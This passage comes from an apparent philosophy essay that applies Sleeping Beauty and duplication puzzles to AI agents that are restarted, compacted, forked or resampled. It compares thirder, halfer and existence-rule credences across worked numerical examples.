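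This version also answers a worry about the thirder's credence of 1/4. Before launch, the designers give "easy" 1/2 although they know that every run will give it 1/4. This conflicts with Reflection, the principle that people should adopt now any credence they know they will rationally hold later. Elga counts Beauty as a counterexample to the principle. But the copies that never get a signal matter too, because they would be certain that the task was easy if they could notice the lack of a signal. On average, two thirds of the places get a signal and a third do not, so the average credence in "easy" is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1 = 1/2, which matches the designers' credence before launch.

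A Lewisian can object that an ordinary restart has no waiting stage. Ackermans replies that having waited is no evidence about the coin, so two people whose evidence is otherwise the same should have the same credence even if only one of them has waited. He concedes that a Lewisian could avoid this conclusion by choosing credences for their average expected accuracy, though he doubts that this defence works. The objection would also make a software agent's credence depend on whether the harness loaded its instructions a second before the start signal or together with it, which is hard to believe.

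### What the attempt number adds

Under Lewis's rule, learning that this is attempt 1 raises the agent's credence in "easy" from 1/2 to 3/4, although nobody has told it anything about the task itself.

Bostrom finds Lewis's reasoning inconsistent. Lewis explained the rise in Beauty's credence by saying that she learns something about where she is in time when she hears that it is Monday. But she learns something similar when she wakes, since she is then in the experiment rather than the evening before it. Lewis gave no reason why the news about Monday should change her credence and waking should not.

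The consequences of Lewis's view get worse as the number of wakings grows. In Bostrom's *Beauty the High Roller*, Beauty wakes, knowing it is Monday, and someone offers her a bet on ten tosses of a fair coin. If all ten land heads, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. Otherwise she loses $100,000 and goes through a million further wakings, each of which she forgets. The chance of ten heads is less than one in a thousand, but on Lewis's view she should be 99.8% sure that all ten will land heads, and should take the bet.

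A retry system can produce the same result without any betting. Suppose an agent solves 1% of a certain kind of problem in its first run and needs 1,000 runs for each of the others. Lewis's rule implies that when the agent learns it is on its first run, it should be 91% confident of solving the problem this time, but only 1% of first runs succeed. I see no way to keep Lewis's rule for an agent that may learn its attempt number.

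Double halfers, including those who follow Meacham's existence rule, avoid this because their credence stays at 1/2. But they have trouble with chance events that happen in every run. Suppose the supervising program tosses a fair coin at the end of each run. Heads after the first run ends the work, tails leads to a second run, and the second toss has no effect. An agent with no attempt number has to estimate the probability that the toss at the end of its current run will land heads. A double halfer gives 1/2 to the first toss landing heads, in which case this is the only run. If the first toss lands tails, the agent could be in either run, and splitting the remaining 1/2 equally gives 1/4 to being in the second. The second toss has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, which adds 1/8 and brings the total to 5/8. The thirder rule gives 1/2.

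Michael Titelbaum raised this objection in 2012, imagining Beauty with the coin in her hand, more than half sure that it would land heads. Joel Pust replied that thirders face a similar conflict, since they too let known chances fix one of the two credences but not the other. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, answers that thirders have a reason for the difference. Being awake rules out a Tuesday after heads, so it is evidence about Monday's toss but not about a toss still to come today.

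*A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer, 2015) uses two coins to show a further problem with the existence rule. In a software version, a program always runs an agent twice, assigns each run at random to server A or server B, and shows each run the name of its server. The probability that both runs got the same server is 1/2, and seeing the name "A" should not change it. Under the existence rule, however, seeing "A" rules out only the case in which both runs are on B and leaves the other three cases equally likely, so the credence that the servers match falls to 1/3. Seeing "B" would also lower it to 1/3. The thirder rule and Lewis's rule both give 1/2.

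Neal's example of the fly on the wall has a counterpart in the retry system. If the harness prints a randomly chosen letter, A or B, at the top of each context, the existence rule's credence in "easy" drops from 1/2 to 4/11. A long random session ID lowers it almost to the thirder's 1/4. An agent's credence that its task is easy should not depend on whether the harness prints an ID.

The thirder rule works best for restarts. It agrees with the log of runs, its answers don't change when runs are given random labels, and it gives sensible answers once the agent learns its attempt number. Its drawback is that it makes the agent, like the presumptuous philosopher, very confident in hypotheses that imply many runs. This is most troubling when the possible number of runs is huge and based on a guess.

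### Agents that leave notes

Memory files can restore some of what an agent loses in a restart. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory that Claude checks before it starts a task, and the standard instructions tell the model to record its progress and to assume that "your context window might be reset at any moment". If an agent with such a directory finds it empty, that is some evidence that it has not been restarted.

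Suppose that each run on a hard task leaves a note recording only that an attempt failed, and that each note survives with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A new run finds no notes. If the task is easy, one run finds no notes. If it is hard, the first run finds none with probability 1, the second with probability 0.1, and the third with probability 0.01, since both earlier notes must be gone. The expected number of runs on a hard task that find no notes is 1.11. The thirder rule gives "easy" a credence of 1/(1 + 1.11), or 0.47. Lewis's rule divides the 1.11 by the three runs of a hard task, which gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 0.73. The existence rule gives 0.50, because the first run finds no notes either way.

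| Chance that each note survives | Thirder rule | Lewis's halfer rule | Existence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The top row is the bare retry system, and the bottom row is the system that tells the agent it is on attempt 1. Agents with a memory file fall between them, depending on how often their notes survive, so amnesia is a matter of degree. If the notes survive nine times in ten, the thirder's answer is close to the answer for an agent that knows its attempt number.

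If the agent finds exactly one note, it knows that the task is hard, but not which attempt it is on. A second run finds one note with probability 0.9. A third run finds exactly one with probability 0.18, since either of the two notes could be missing. The thirder rule and Lewis's rule then both give a probability of 5/6 that this is the second attempt.

These calculations show that an agent should count only the runs in which it would see what it sees now. A hard task takes three runs, but an agent that finds no notes cannot be in a third run where it would find two, so it should give that run no weight. For the same reason, to set its credence, the agent needs to know how many of the supervising program's starts would have looked like this one, not just how many there are.

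### Compaction as partial amnesia

After compaction, an agent can tell from the summary that it has forgotten something, but it may not be able to tell how much. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes how developers can keep the last few turns word for word and compact a conversation again when it already begins with a summary. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that each summary is the agent's only record of the part of the conversation it covers, and that the next summary is made from it. After several rounds, an agent may be reading a summary of summaries with no indication of how many rounds there were.

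The resulting ignorance can look just like Beauty's. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that because compaction loses information, two different histories can produce the same compacted context, and an agent cannot tell from that context alone which history it had. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) observes that the agent also cannot notice a mistake in the summary by reading it. The important difference from Beauty's case is that the two histories belong to different possible worlds. In one the agent has worked for an hour, say, and in the other for six. Meacham discusses a similar case, in which he last saw a clock at 6:00 and does not know whether it is now 7:00 or 7:05. His question about his own position in time is also a question about the world, namely how much time passed between two events.

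So the three rules usually agree about compaction. If each possible history contains at most one moment at which the agent has exactly this context, then under all three, the agent should weight each history by its prior probability and by the chance that it would lead to this summary. Evidence about what summaries lose can help the agent estimate that chance. In the experiments in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), agents kept track of their goal and progress because they could reread their files, but they lost rules that existed only in the context. On average, about one in three of these rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two in three after the tenth.

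An agent could use figures like these to estimate how long it has been working. Suppose its summary refers to the user's three rules but lists only one, and it considers one compaction and ten equally likely. If each rule goes missing independently, with probability 1/3 after one compaction and 2/3 after ten, the chance of losing exactly two rules is 2/9 after one and 4/9 after ten. The agent should then be 2/3 confident that it has been through ten. Independence is a simplification, since a real summarizer might well drop related rules together.

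The Sleeping Beauty problem arises again if an agent gets stuck. It may read the files, try a repair, fail, and receive a summary that records only that the tests are still failing. If the next pass ends with the same summary, the agent can't tell which pass it is in, so each pass has to count separately, as if compaction had started a new run. If easy tasks involve one such pass and hard tasks three, the credence that the task is easy is the same as in the retry system, 1/4 by the thirder rule and 1/2 by the others.

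An agent's beliefs about how far along a task is can affect its work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it sensed that its context was running out. Anthropic responded by adding full resets to the harness. For compaction, the simplest remedy for uncertainty about elapsed work is for the harness to count compactions and put the count next to the summary. Without it, designers may not know what information the agent has about elapsed work, because they cannot always read the summary. OpenAI, for example, encrypts the compacted record that its server returns and does not intend it to be human-readable.

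### Where restarts differ from Beauty's wakings

Nothing Beauty does on Monday affects the coin. But a supervising program usually restarts an agent because the last run failed, so the number of runs depends on the task and on how the agent handled it. This makes the attempt number much more informative. Suppose easy and hard tasks are equally likely, a run succeeds with probability 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.3 on hard ones, and the program allows up to three runs. By the thirder rule and the existence rule, an agent that knows its attempt number should have credence 1/2 that the task is easy on attempt 1, 1/8 on attempt 2 and 1/50 on attempt 3.

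If the agent isn't told its attempt number, the thirder's credence that the task is easy is about 1/3, since an easy task now takes 1.11 runs on average and a hard one 2.19. The agent should also be warier of the obvious solution. Any earlier run would have started from the same context and probably thought of that solution first, and if it had worked, the current run would not exist.

A supervisor may restart an agent for reasons other than failure. The resets that Anthropic added for Claude Sonnet 4.5 happened because the work was long, so a high number of them would indicate a large task, but not necessarily a difficult one. An agent needs to know why its supervisor restarts it as well as how often, because the same average number of runs can justify different conclusions about the task in different systems.

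The other large difference is that an agent, unlike Beauty, can often write itself a message. For long software projects, Anthropic recommends that each session update a progress log before it ends, but a run that crashes never reaches that step. Failed attempts would then be the most likely to leave no trace, so an empty directory would be weaker evidence of a first attempt than the overall survival rate of notes suggests. A run that writes a line as soon as it starts avoids most of this problem, and the next run can count the lines to work out its attempt number. The log has to be kept where the supervising program does not restore files, or the program will erase it along with the failed edits.

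## Forking a session into parallel branches

Unlike a restarted agent, which has lost the record of its earlier runs, a forked agent has lost nothing, because each branch has the whole conversation up to the fork in its context. But a branch may not know whether there is another branch and, if so, which of the two it is.

In Anthropic's version of the login example, the user forks the session after the agent has read the login code, so that one branch can try OAuth2 while the original continues with JWT, another way to handle logins. Before the fork, only one run has this context, so the agent knows its position even if the user has announced the plan. It may doubt that the user will fork the session, but that is uncertainty about the world rather than about its position.

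Suppose the user forks the session and sends "carry on" to both branches. The two runs then read the same text, and neither can tell whether it is the original or the copy. If the user never mentioned the fork, neither can tell that it happened, because an unforked session would look the same.

Finally, the user tells one branch to use OAuth2 and the other to use JWT. An agent that knows this plan can tell from its instruction which branch it is in. Without that knowledge, it learns what to do next but not whether there is another branch with different instructions.

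The middle stage often doesn't happen. A language model computes only when the harness gives it input, so if the first messages after the fork differ, no branch runs on the shared context alone. The stage is still useful in calculations, because a branch's credences after a distinguishing message depend on what they would have been without that message.

### The argument for equal credence

In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Dr. Evil is in a battlestation on the moon, ready to destroy the Earth, when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force has put a duplicate of him in a replica of the station, with experiences that always match his, and will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should give credence 1/2 to being the duplicate and should therefore surrender.

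Elga's principle is that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. Two centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centers are in subjectively indistinguishable states. Without the same-world condition, everyone would have to consider it as likely as not that they are a brain in a vat, which Elga calls absurd. If a session has been forked and both the original and the copy are running, the agent should, by this principle, give equal credence to being either one. The principle doesn't determine how likely it is that the user forked the session.

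Dr. Evil might object that he remembers a whole life as Dr. Evil and should trust those memories. Elga answers with a case from Stalnaker. O'Leary, locked in the trunk of his car, wakes at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the first waking. Remembering no earlier waking at 1:00 gives him no reason to think it is 1:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, a branch can trust the copied history about what the login code contains, but not as evidence that it is the original.

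That makes it reasonable to be unsure, but not yet to be exactly 50% sure. Elga gets to 1/2 through several cases about a man called Al. In Duplication, researchers copy Al while he sleeps, and both wake in indistinguishable states. Toss & Duplication adds a coin with a 10% chance of heads, which has no effect on the copying. Al's opinion about who he is should be the same in both cases. Write HA for "heads, and I am Al", TD for "tails, and I am the duplicate", and so on. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences on waking:

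1. Cr(H) = 0.1
2. Cr(H | HA or TA) = 0.1
3. Cr(H | HA or TD) = 0.1

In the second and third claims, the credence in heads is Cr(HA) divided by the credence in the whole condition. Both come to 0.1, so the two conditions must have equal credence, which means Cr(TA) = Cr(TD). If the coin landed tails, Al is equally likely to be himself or the duplicate. The toss has no bearing on who he is, so the same is true if the coin landed heads or if there is no coin.

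Elga defends the third claim, the controversial one, with a case called Coma. The researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Whoever wakes knows that either HA or TD is true. Elga thinks this person has neither gained nor lost information relevant to the toss, and so should still give heads a probability of 10%. If he trusted his memories instead, he would wake up believing that the coin had landed heads, whichever way it had landed.

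Azhar, Guth and Namjoo argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) that this reasoning is circular. Let p be Al's credence that he is Al before he learns that only one person woke. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads in Coma should be 0.1p ÷ (0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)), which is 0.1 if p is 1/2 but 1/2 if p is 0.9. So heads stays at 10% only for someone who already thinks the two identities equally likely. Elga replied by email that the third claim could be assumed without defense, as long as it is plausible independently of the conclusion. Azhar and colleagues agree that this would remove the circularity, but they don't find the claim independently plausible. They still regard equal credence as a reasonable default.

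A software example gives the claim some independent support. Suppose a harness forks a session 1,000 times, each time tossing a coin with a 10% chance of heads and continuing only the original on heads and only the copy on tails. Exactly one run continues after each fork, so about 100 of the 1,000 continuing runs follow heads, whichever run counts as the original. Runs that were 90% sure of being the original would give heads a probability of 1/2 on learning that they had been continued, and would be badly wrong about the coin. The argument falls short of a proof because it assumes that a run should regard itself as typical of the runs that share its context, as the thirder's frequency argument also does.

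Equal credence also depends on both branches running, but after Claude Code's branch command the original may never continue. Suppose users reopen one original in five and each continuation begins with the same message. Out of 1,000 forks, 1,000 copies and 200 originals continue, so a branch should be 83% confident that it is the copy. This is consistent with Elga's principle, which requires equal credence only within possible worlds where both branches run.

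Elga is uneasy that, on his view, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his station with hundreds of brains in his own mental state, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Defense Force could respond by creating thousands of brains, and he could respond with millions. An AI agent can be manipulated in the same way, since anyone who can run its context many times can change what it ought to believe about its position.

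### Weatherson's objection

Weatherson argues in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* that the principle confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because there is good reason to give each slot the same probability. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, and nobody is in a position to give it a precise probability. Weatherson treats "I am the original" as uncertain in the same way. Al could then treat his two possible identities alike by giving both the same range of credences, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1, instead of giving each 1/2.

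On this view, Al's credence in heads in Coma also becomes a range. Weatherson compares him with Jane, who knows nothing about horses but knows that her neighbour Mack picks one by rolling a fair die. When she hears Mack celebrating, she learns that the die matched the winner, and her precise credence of 1/6 that he rolled a two becomes as vague as her credence that horse two won. Elga assumes that Al should keep his credence in heads unless he has a reason to change it, but Weatherson denies that lacking a reason to change it is a reason to keep it.

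Part of Weatherson's case is weaker for software. He points out that Al will have some fleeting thoughts on waking, and for all Al knows, they are likelier in Al than in the duplicate. But two branches run the same weights on the same text, so every possible next word has the same probability in both. Developers can also turn the uncertainty into a risk with known probabilities by having the harness toss a fair coin to decide which branch gets the OAuth2 instruction. If p is a branch's credence that it is the original, its credence that it will get the instruction is p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1/2, which is 1/2 whatever p is, even if p is a range from 0 to 1. Without a random assignment, a defender of equal credence has to rely on symmetry and on logs, and Weatherson can still call the question uncertain. But a range as wide as 0 to 1 gives the agent almost no help with decisions.

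Weatherson's other objection concerns infinity. Dr. Evil tells Morgan that he has made infinitely many duplicates of her and numbered them. If she gives every number equal credence, each must get probability 0, although she is certain that she has one of them. This breaks the rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. No computer runs infinitely many branches, but Weatherson argues that the mere possibility is enough to cause trouble. In his example, Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus on a six. Otherwise he tentatively releases him, makes two duplicates and rolls again for both of them. The number of duplicates doubles each round until he rolls a six. The die gives Odysseus a 1/6 chance of torture, but more than half of all the Odysseuses are tortured, however many rounds there are.

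A limit on the number of rounds removes the conflict. Suppose a supervising program starts with one branch and rolls a die each round. On a six, it audits all the current branches and stops. Otherwise, it replaces each branch with two new ones. If ten rounds pass without a six, it stops, and none of the 1,023 branches is audited. With this limit, the thirder rule gives each branch a probability of exactly 1/6 of being audited, because on average a sixth of the branches in each round are audited.

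### A fork that depends on a coin

Suppose the supervising program tosses a fair coin after the agent has read the login code. On heads the session continues unforked, and on tails the program forks it. Each continuation then reads "carry on". The agent knows the arrangement, so it knows it could be in the unforked session, the original branch or the copy.

This is Beauty's experiment with a copy in place of the second waking, as in Bostrom's Doppelganger variant. Reading "carry on" corresponds to waking up, and learning that this is the original session corresponds to learning that it is Monday, so the credences in heads match those in the Beauty table. Lewis's rule gives 1/2 only if T leaves out the stretch before the toss. If that stretch counts as a separate run whenever the program forks the session, the rule gives 3/5.

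Schwarz's *Belief update across fission* (2015) defends the halfer's answer for this kind of case. While Fred sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and rebuilds it on a moon called Monday. If a coin lands tails, it also rebuilds him on a second moon, Tuesday. Under Schwarz's rule, Fred's credence in each possibility first passes to his successor in that possibility, and is divided if there are several. He then eliminates what his new evidence excludes and rescales the rest. He wakes with credence 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each of the two tails positions. If he then learns that he is on Monday, his credence in heads rises to 2/3.

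Schwarz's main argument is that it is irrational for credence in an unchanging fact to be certain to rise whatever one learns. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to a fork in which one branch reads "use OAuth2" and the other reads "use JWT", and 1/2 to a single session in which the user picks one of the two at random. When the agent reads "use OAuth2", the thirder rule and the existence rule both raise its credence in a fork to 2/3, and they would do the same if it read "use JWT". Schwarz's own rule keeps the credence at 1/2.

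Out of 1,000 such sessions in the log, about 500 continue as one run and 500 as two. Before the fork, about half of the 1,000 runs are in sessions that will fork. Afterward, about 1,000 of the 1,500 runs that read one of these instructions are in forked sessions. The proportion rises from about 1/2 to 2/3 because each fork adds a run.

Which credence is more accurate also depends on whether the branches' errors are added or averaged. Suppose each branch's penalty is the squared error of its credence x in heads. The expected total penalty across all branches is smallest at x = 1/3. If the branches of one session share a single averaged penalty, the best value is 1/2. Schwarz prefers the average, since a group of people who share a false belief gets no closer to the truth when one of them leaves. But the agent is estimating something about its present run, and each run in the log is a separate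 estimate.

Schwarz also points out an awkward consequence of his rule. If the program tells the original session that it is the original, then has it toss a fair coin to decide whether the copy starts at all, under his rule the session should be 2/3 confident before the toss that the coin will land heads. Lewis's rule has the same problem with agents that learn their attempt number, and the result is no easier to accept in the forking case.

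In *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024), Jones and Müller derive the thirder's numbers without a long series of tosses. They imagine copying a woman called Freya into a huge number of laboratories and tossing a coin in each, creating one more Freya there if it lands heads. About two thirds of all the Freyas are then in laboratories where the coin landed heads, so by Elga's principle each should give heads a probability of 2/3. Jones and Müller also assume that telling a Freya her laboratory's number before the toss should not change her prediction. Since a Freya who knows her laboratory faces a single toss, 2/3 is right for one toss too. Bostrom's hybrid model, by contrast, gives 1/2 for a single experiment.

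This leads equally informed people to disagree. Each laboratory also contains Wigner, and heads duplicates Freya but not him. He knows everything she knows but gives heads a probability of 1/2. If heads produced a thousand Freyas, she would be almost certain of heads and he would still say 1/2. Jones and Müller prove that Elga's principle, the assumption about laboratory numbers and the requirement that equally informed people agree are jointly inconsistent. An agent and its user can disagree in the same way about whether the program forked the session. Both are well calibrated by their own records, because the user's records have one entry per toss and the agent's have one per continuation.

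Schwarz does not think Fred and Beauty must get the same answer. In 2015 he noted that one version of his rule, which connects present credences to beliefs about one's earlier credences, gives Beauty 1/3 but Fred 1/2. *Sleeping Beauty as losing track of time* models Beauty as a case of fission, in which her Sunday state has two successors, because any change she makes to her beliefs on Monday also fixes what she will believe on Tuesday. This description is close to literal for software, since a retry starts from the same saved text as the first attempt.

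### Forks within forks

Suppose the harness forks a session into branches A and B, lets each work for a turn, and then forks B into B1 and B2. It then sends all three branches the same message describing both forks. How confident should a branch be that it is A?

Counting the runs gives A a probability of 1/3, because A is one of three runs with this context. Halving the probability at each split gives 1/2 to A and 1/4 each to B1 and B2.

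A serious argument supports halving. After the first fork, each branch gave 1/2 to being A. Everyone knew that the second fork was coming, so learning that it has happened gives no reason to favour A or B, and the credence should not change. Schwarz makes this point with two planets that have been perfect duplicates until now. Fred is about to undergo fission on one of them. If he gives each planet 1/2, stability requires that he afterwards give 1/2 to being on the planet without fission and 1/4 to being each of the two successors on the other. Schwarz accepts that this conflicts with Elga's principle, and concludes that two perfectly rational agents could have the same prior credences and the same evidence and still disagree.

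The case for counting is that nothing in the three contexts distinguishes the branches, and that over 1,000 sessions only 1,000 of the 3,000 runs that read the message are A. Halving also makes the answer depend on how the copies were made. A user who wants three identical branches can fork the original twice, or fork it once and then fork the copy. The three histories on disk are the same either way, but halving gives the original 1/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Schwarz can avoid this by treating copies made before any of them runs as a single three-way split. The two ways of forking then give different answers only if the branches run between forks. Even in that case, a branch that knows only that there are three branches, and not the order in which they arose, can't apply halving. If the question is which branch it is now, 1/3 is the better probability for A, since that is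 how often such runs are A.

A's knowledge of the second split matters because it determines which runs share A's context. Regardless of when B split, A should assign probability 1/2 to being A while it is still reading its first message after the original fork, because only A and the undivided B ever read that text. When all three branches read that B has split, the probability drops to 1/3. If the harness sends that message only to B1 and B2, they know that they are not A, and A can work out that it is A once it notices that the expected message has not come.

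The second split might also depend on a fair coin, with every branch reading only "carry on". There is then always one A and either one or two Bs, for an average of 1.5 Bs. The thirder rule gives A a credence of 1/2.5, or 0.4, while halving still gives 1/2.

### What to expect before a fork

An agent may know that its user is about to fork the session, and that one branch will read "use OAuth2" and the other "use JWT". It is unclear whether the agent can still be uncertain about what it will read next.

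One answer is that each branch is equally likely. Elga's principle does not quite imply this, since before the fork there are no copies to be indifferent between. Jones and Müller suggest extending it by considering a moment when both copies exist but neither has opened its eyes. Both should then give each outcome 1/2, so if the original expects to become one of them, she should adopt the credence they would share. They offer this only as one rule a person could adopt. Classical physics gives no probability here, and repeating the experiment doesn't help, because every repetition produces one copy of each kind. Likewise, a log of 1,000 forks contains 1,000 OAuth2 branches and 1,000 JWT branches, whatever chance the agent assigned to each.

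Another answer, which Schwarz defends, is that there is no uncertainty. Uncertainty requires more than one way things could be, and if Fred knows that he will wake on both moons, he has no fact left to learn. Lewis's account of personal identity leaves more room for doubt, because it implies that two people share Fred's body until the split, and each could wonder which of them he is. Schwarz shows that his rule gives the same credences after the fork on either view, so he thinks the choice between them matters little.

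Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, argues that the fundamental question for physics is what an agent should expect to observe next, rather than what the world is like. A revised version, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), explicitly covers copied AIs. It assumes that universal induction, a formal method of predicting the future from past data, works even where no outsider could check the result. The probabilities of what an agent will observe next would then depend on the information that makes up the agent and its successors. Müller's evidence is indirect, namely that the theory also predicts familiar things, such as that agents will seem to live in an external world with simple laws. An engineer who needs a probability for an ordinary fork would have to accept a theory far more controversial than the question it answers.

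An agent also has a simpler reason to answer 1/2. Suppose the harness prompts the agent, just before the fork, for the probability x that the next message will say OAuth2, and scores the answer by squared error in both branches. The error is (1 − x)² in one branch and x² in the other, and the sum is smallest at x = 1/2. Someone who agrees with Schwarz that nothing is uncertain could still answer 1/2.

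The agent can plan for the fork without predicting which message it will see next. It can write a note to check the redirect address first if the next message says OAuth2, and to check when the tokens expire if it says JWT. Each branch inherits the note and follows the instruction that applies to it.

Treating the branches as chances can lead to a worse plan. Suppose the user will fork a session into ten branches, eight of which will need to read a long file that takes two minutes of computing time. If the agent treats this as an 80% chance of needing the file, it will put off reading it, since waiting uses an expected 1.6 minutes and reading it now uses two. But eight branches will then each spend two minutes reading it, or 16 in total, when reading it once before the fork would have taken two. The agent should therefore plan around how many branches will need the file. It still needs an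 ordinary credence about whether the fork will happen, and if the branches share a payoff, they must also work out how to act together.

Schwarz describes a related idea from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Someone facing a split has a "caring measure" over the branches instead of a credence about which one they will be. The measure is how much each branch counts in their decisions. The file example weights all ten branches equally. A user who intends to keep the OAuth2 branch and use the other only for comparison could tell the agent to weight the two unequally.

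### Telling the branches apart

After a fork, the branches' texts usually diverge within a few words even if their inputs match, because the harness draws each branch's words at random. A branch cannot use this divergence to work out which branch it is. Elga's principle no longer applies directly, since the two states now differ, but a branch that starts with a credence of 1/2 in being either one should keep it after producing words that were equally likely in both.

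A branch can use its session ID to tell whether it is the original or the copy if the shared history records the ID from before the fork. Only the copy gets a new ID, so a branch whose current ID matches the recorded one is the original. Without that record, the branch can't tell which it is from its ID. The folder path works in a similar way if the user gives each branch its own directory. So does a missing permission, if the history shows that the user granted it.

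Edits by another branch in a shared folder are evidence that a fork occurred, but not of which branch the agent is in. Suppose the probability of a fork was 1/2, and that if there is another branch, it will have changed a shared file with probability 0.8 by the time the agent looks. A human colleague will have changed one with probability 0.1, whether or not there was a fork. Under the thirder rule, the agent's credence in a fork is 2/3 before it looks. This rises to 94% if it finds a change it did not make and falls to 29% if it finds none. If the agent had its own folder, finding no changes would not change its credence.

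As with attempt numbers, the developer can remove the doubt by writing "You are branch 2 of 3" in the first message after the fork. "You are branch 2" is less useful because it leaves the agent unsure how many other branches there are and whether they are still running.

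## Resampling an answer and replaying a run

A forked session usually leaves the user with several continuations to work in. Resampling also produces several continuations of one context, but the user generally wants only one, and a person or program discards the others. An agent writing an answer may therefore be unsure whether anyone will use it, or how many other runs are answering the same request.

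### Several outputs and one answer

Chat programs often have a regenerate button. When a user who dislikes an answer presses it, the model answers again from the context as it stood before the first answer. In best-of-n selection, the harness draws n outputs from one context, and a test suite or a second model picks the best. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two further methods. In Tree-of-Thought, the model proposes several possible steps in a line of reasoning, and the harness extends the promising ones. In self-consistency, the model works through a problem many times, and the harness combines the answers by a vote.

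Suppose the harness draws eight outputs for every request and delivers one. The eight outputs are separate runs that start from the same text, so an agent that has not yet written anything should assign probability 1/8 to the user reading its output. The three credence rules agree on this because every request leads to the same number of runs.

The probability changes once the agent knows something about how good its output is. Suppose each of the eight outputs passes the tests with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The harness picks at random among those that pass, or among all eight if none does. An agent that knows its output passed should be 39% confident that the harness will deliver it. An agent that knows its output failed should be only 1% confident, because the harness would deliver it only if the other seven also failed and the random pick then fell on it.

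A harness could also draw more outputs for harder tasks, say four for an easy task and twelve for a hard one. If the two kinds are equally common, the average is still eight. An agent that can see how hard its task is should put its chance of delivery at 1/4 on an easy task and 1/12 on a hard one. If it can't tell, the thirder rule makes it 3/4 confident that the task is hard, since twelve of every sixteen runs are on hard tasks. Its chance of delivery is then 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/12, which is 1/8 again. Under the other two rules, an agent that has not yet written anything considers easy and hard equally likely, which makes its chance of delivery 1/6. The log of 1,000 requests would contain 8,000 runs and 1,000 delivered outputs, so 1/8 is the better forecast.

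In a tree search, the chance that the harness keeps a proposed step does not shrink with depth. Suppose the model proposes four possible next steps, the harness keeps the best, and the model continues from there. A run that proposes one of the four candidates for the fifth step has a 1/4 chance that the harness will keep it, not a (1/4)^5 chance, because the harness only extends steps it has kept, so the four earlier steps in the run's context have already been selected.

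The regenerate button works differently again, because the user has normally read every answer, including the ones they rejected. The agent can be fairly sure that the user will read its answer, but not that they will keep it. It also can't tell whether the user has already rejected earlier answers to the same question, so, like a restarted agent, it has some reason to be wary of the most obvious answer.

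### What an agent's own random tokens tell it

An agent's random tokens don't help it work out which run it is in, just as they don't after a fork. But under the existence rule, they change its credence about how many runs there are.

Suppose the harness tosses a fair coin and draws one output on heads and two on tails. Each run then reads k random bits of its own. With one bit, an agent might read 0. The probability that some run reads 0 is 1/2 on heads and 3/4 on tails, since three of the four equally likely pairs of bits contain a 0. The existence rule weights the hypotheses by these probabilities, so the credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 0.40. With k bits, the probability that a given run reads exactly the agent's string is 2^−k. Substituting this for q in the formula for Neal's fly on the wall gives a credence in heads of 1/(3 − 2^−k), which is 0.36 for two bits and tends to 1/3 as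 k grows. The thirder rule gives 1/3 and Lewis's halfer rule gives 1/2, however many bits the agent reads.

A language model's own words have the same effect as the bits. If the model gave each token it wrote a probability of 0.9, a particular run of ten tokens has probability 0.35, and the existence rule gives a credence in heads of 0.38. After fifty such tokens, that credence is 0.334. An agent that followed the rule would become steadily more confident, over a sentence or two, that the harness had drawn a second output.

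This looks like an objection to the rule because the agent knows in advance that its credence in heads will fall from 1/2 to 0.40, whether the first bit is 0 or 1. On the ordinary theory of learning, a person's present credence is the average of the credences they might have after the next observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. Here that average is 0.40, not 1/2.

*Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, a blog post that builds on Neal's work, answers a reader who raised this point. The post imagines Beauty as an AI whose only input after waking is a string of random bits. The averaging argument requires observations that exclude each other, but the existence rule conditions on "some run reads 0" or "some run reads 1", and after tails both can be true. Their probabilities in the example above are 5/8 each, which add up to more than 1. The arithmetic is consistent, since 5/8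 × 0.40 + 5/8 × 0.40 = 1/2.

Barlow regards this overlap as the mistake. An agent that reads a 0 learns that its own bit is 0. This implies that some run reads 0, but that is a weaker fact, and conditioning on a weaker fact than the one observed can give badly wrong answers. Barlow's example comes from a cosmological model by James Hartle and Mark Srednicki, in which the universe passes through many cycles, each red or blue. In a software version, a harness starts 1,000 runs. Beforehand, it is equally likely that all of them will read "red" or that one will read "red" and the other 999 "blue". A run that reads "red" should be almost certain that all of them do. The thirder rule and Lewis's rule both give the arrangement with only one "red" a probability of 1/1001. The existence rule leaves it at 1/2, because at least one run was certain to read "red" in either arrangement.

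Neal had already seen that conditioning on only part of the evidence gives wrong answers. In his example, an experiment has between 1 and 20 subjects, with each number equally likely, and every subject tosses a coin three times. You are a subject, and you get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on the fact that some subject got this sequence, the probability that you are the only subject is 0.0093, and the probability that there are 20 is 0.069. Neal thinks these figures are wrong because it should not matter which sequence you got. He instead conditions on everything you remember, including details such as your opinion of rice pudding. It is then very unlikely that any subject matches you, and each extra subject adds about the same small chance of a match. The two probabilities become 0.0048 and 0.095, the same as if you had assumed that a larger experiment was more likely to recruit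 you.

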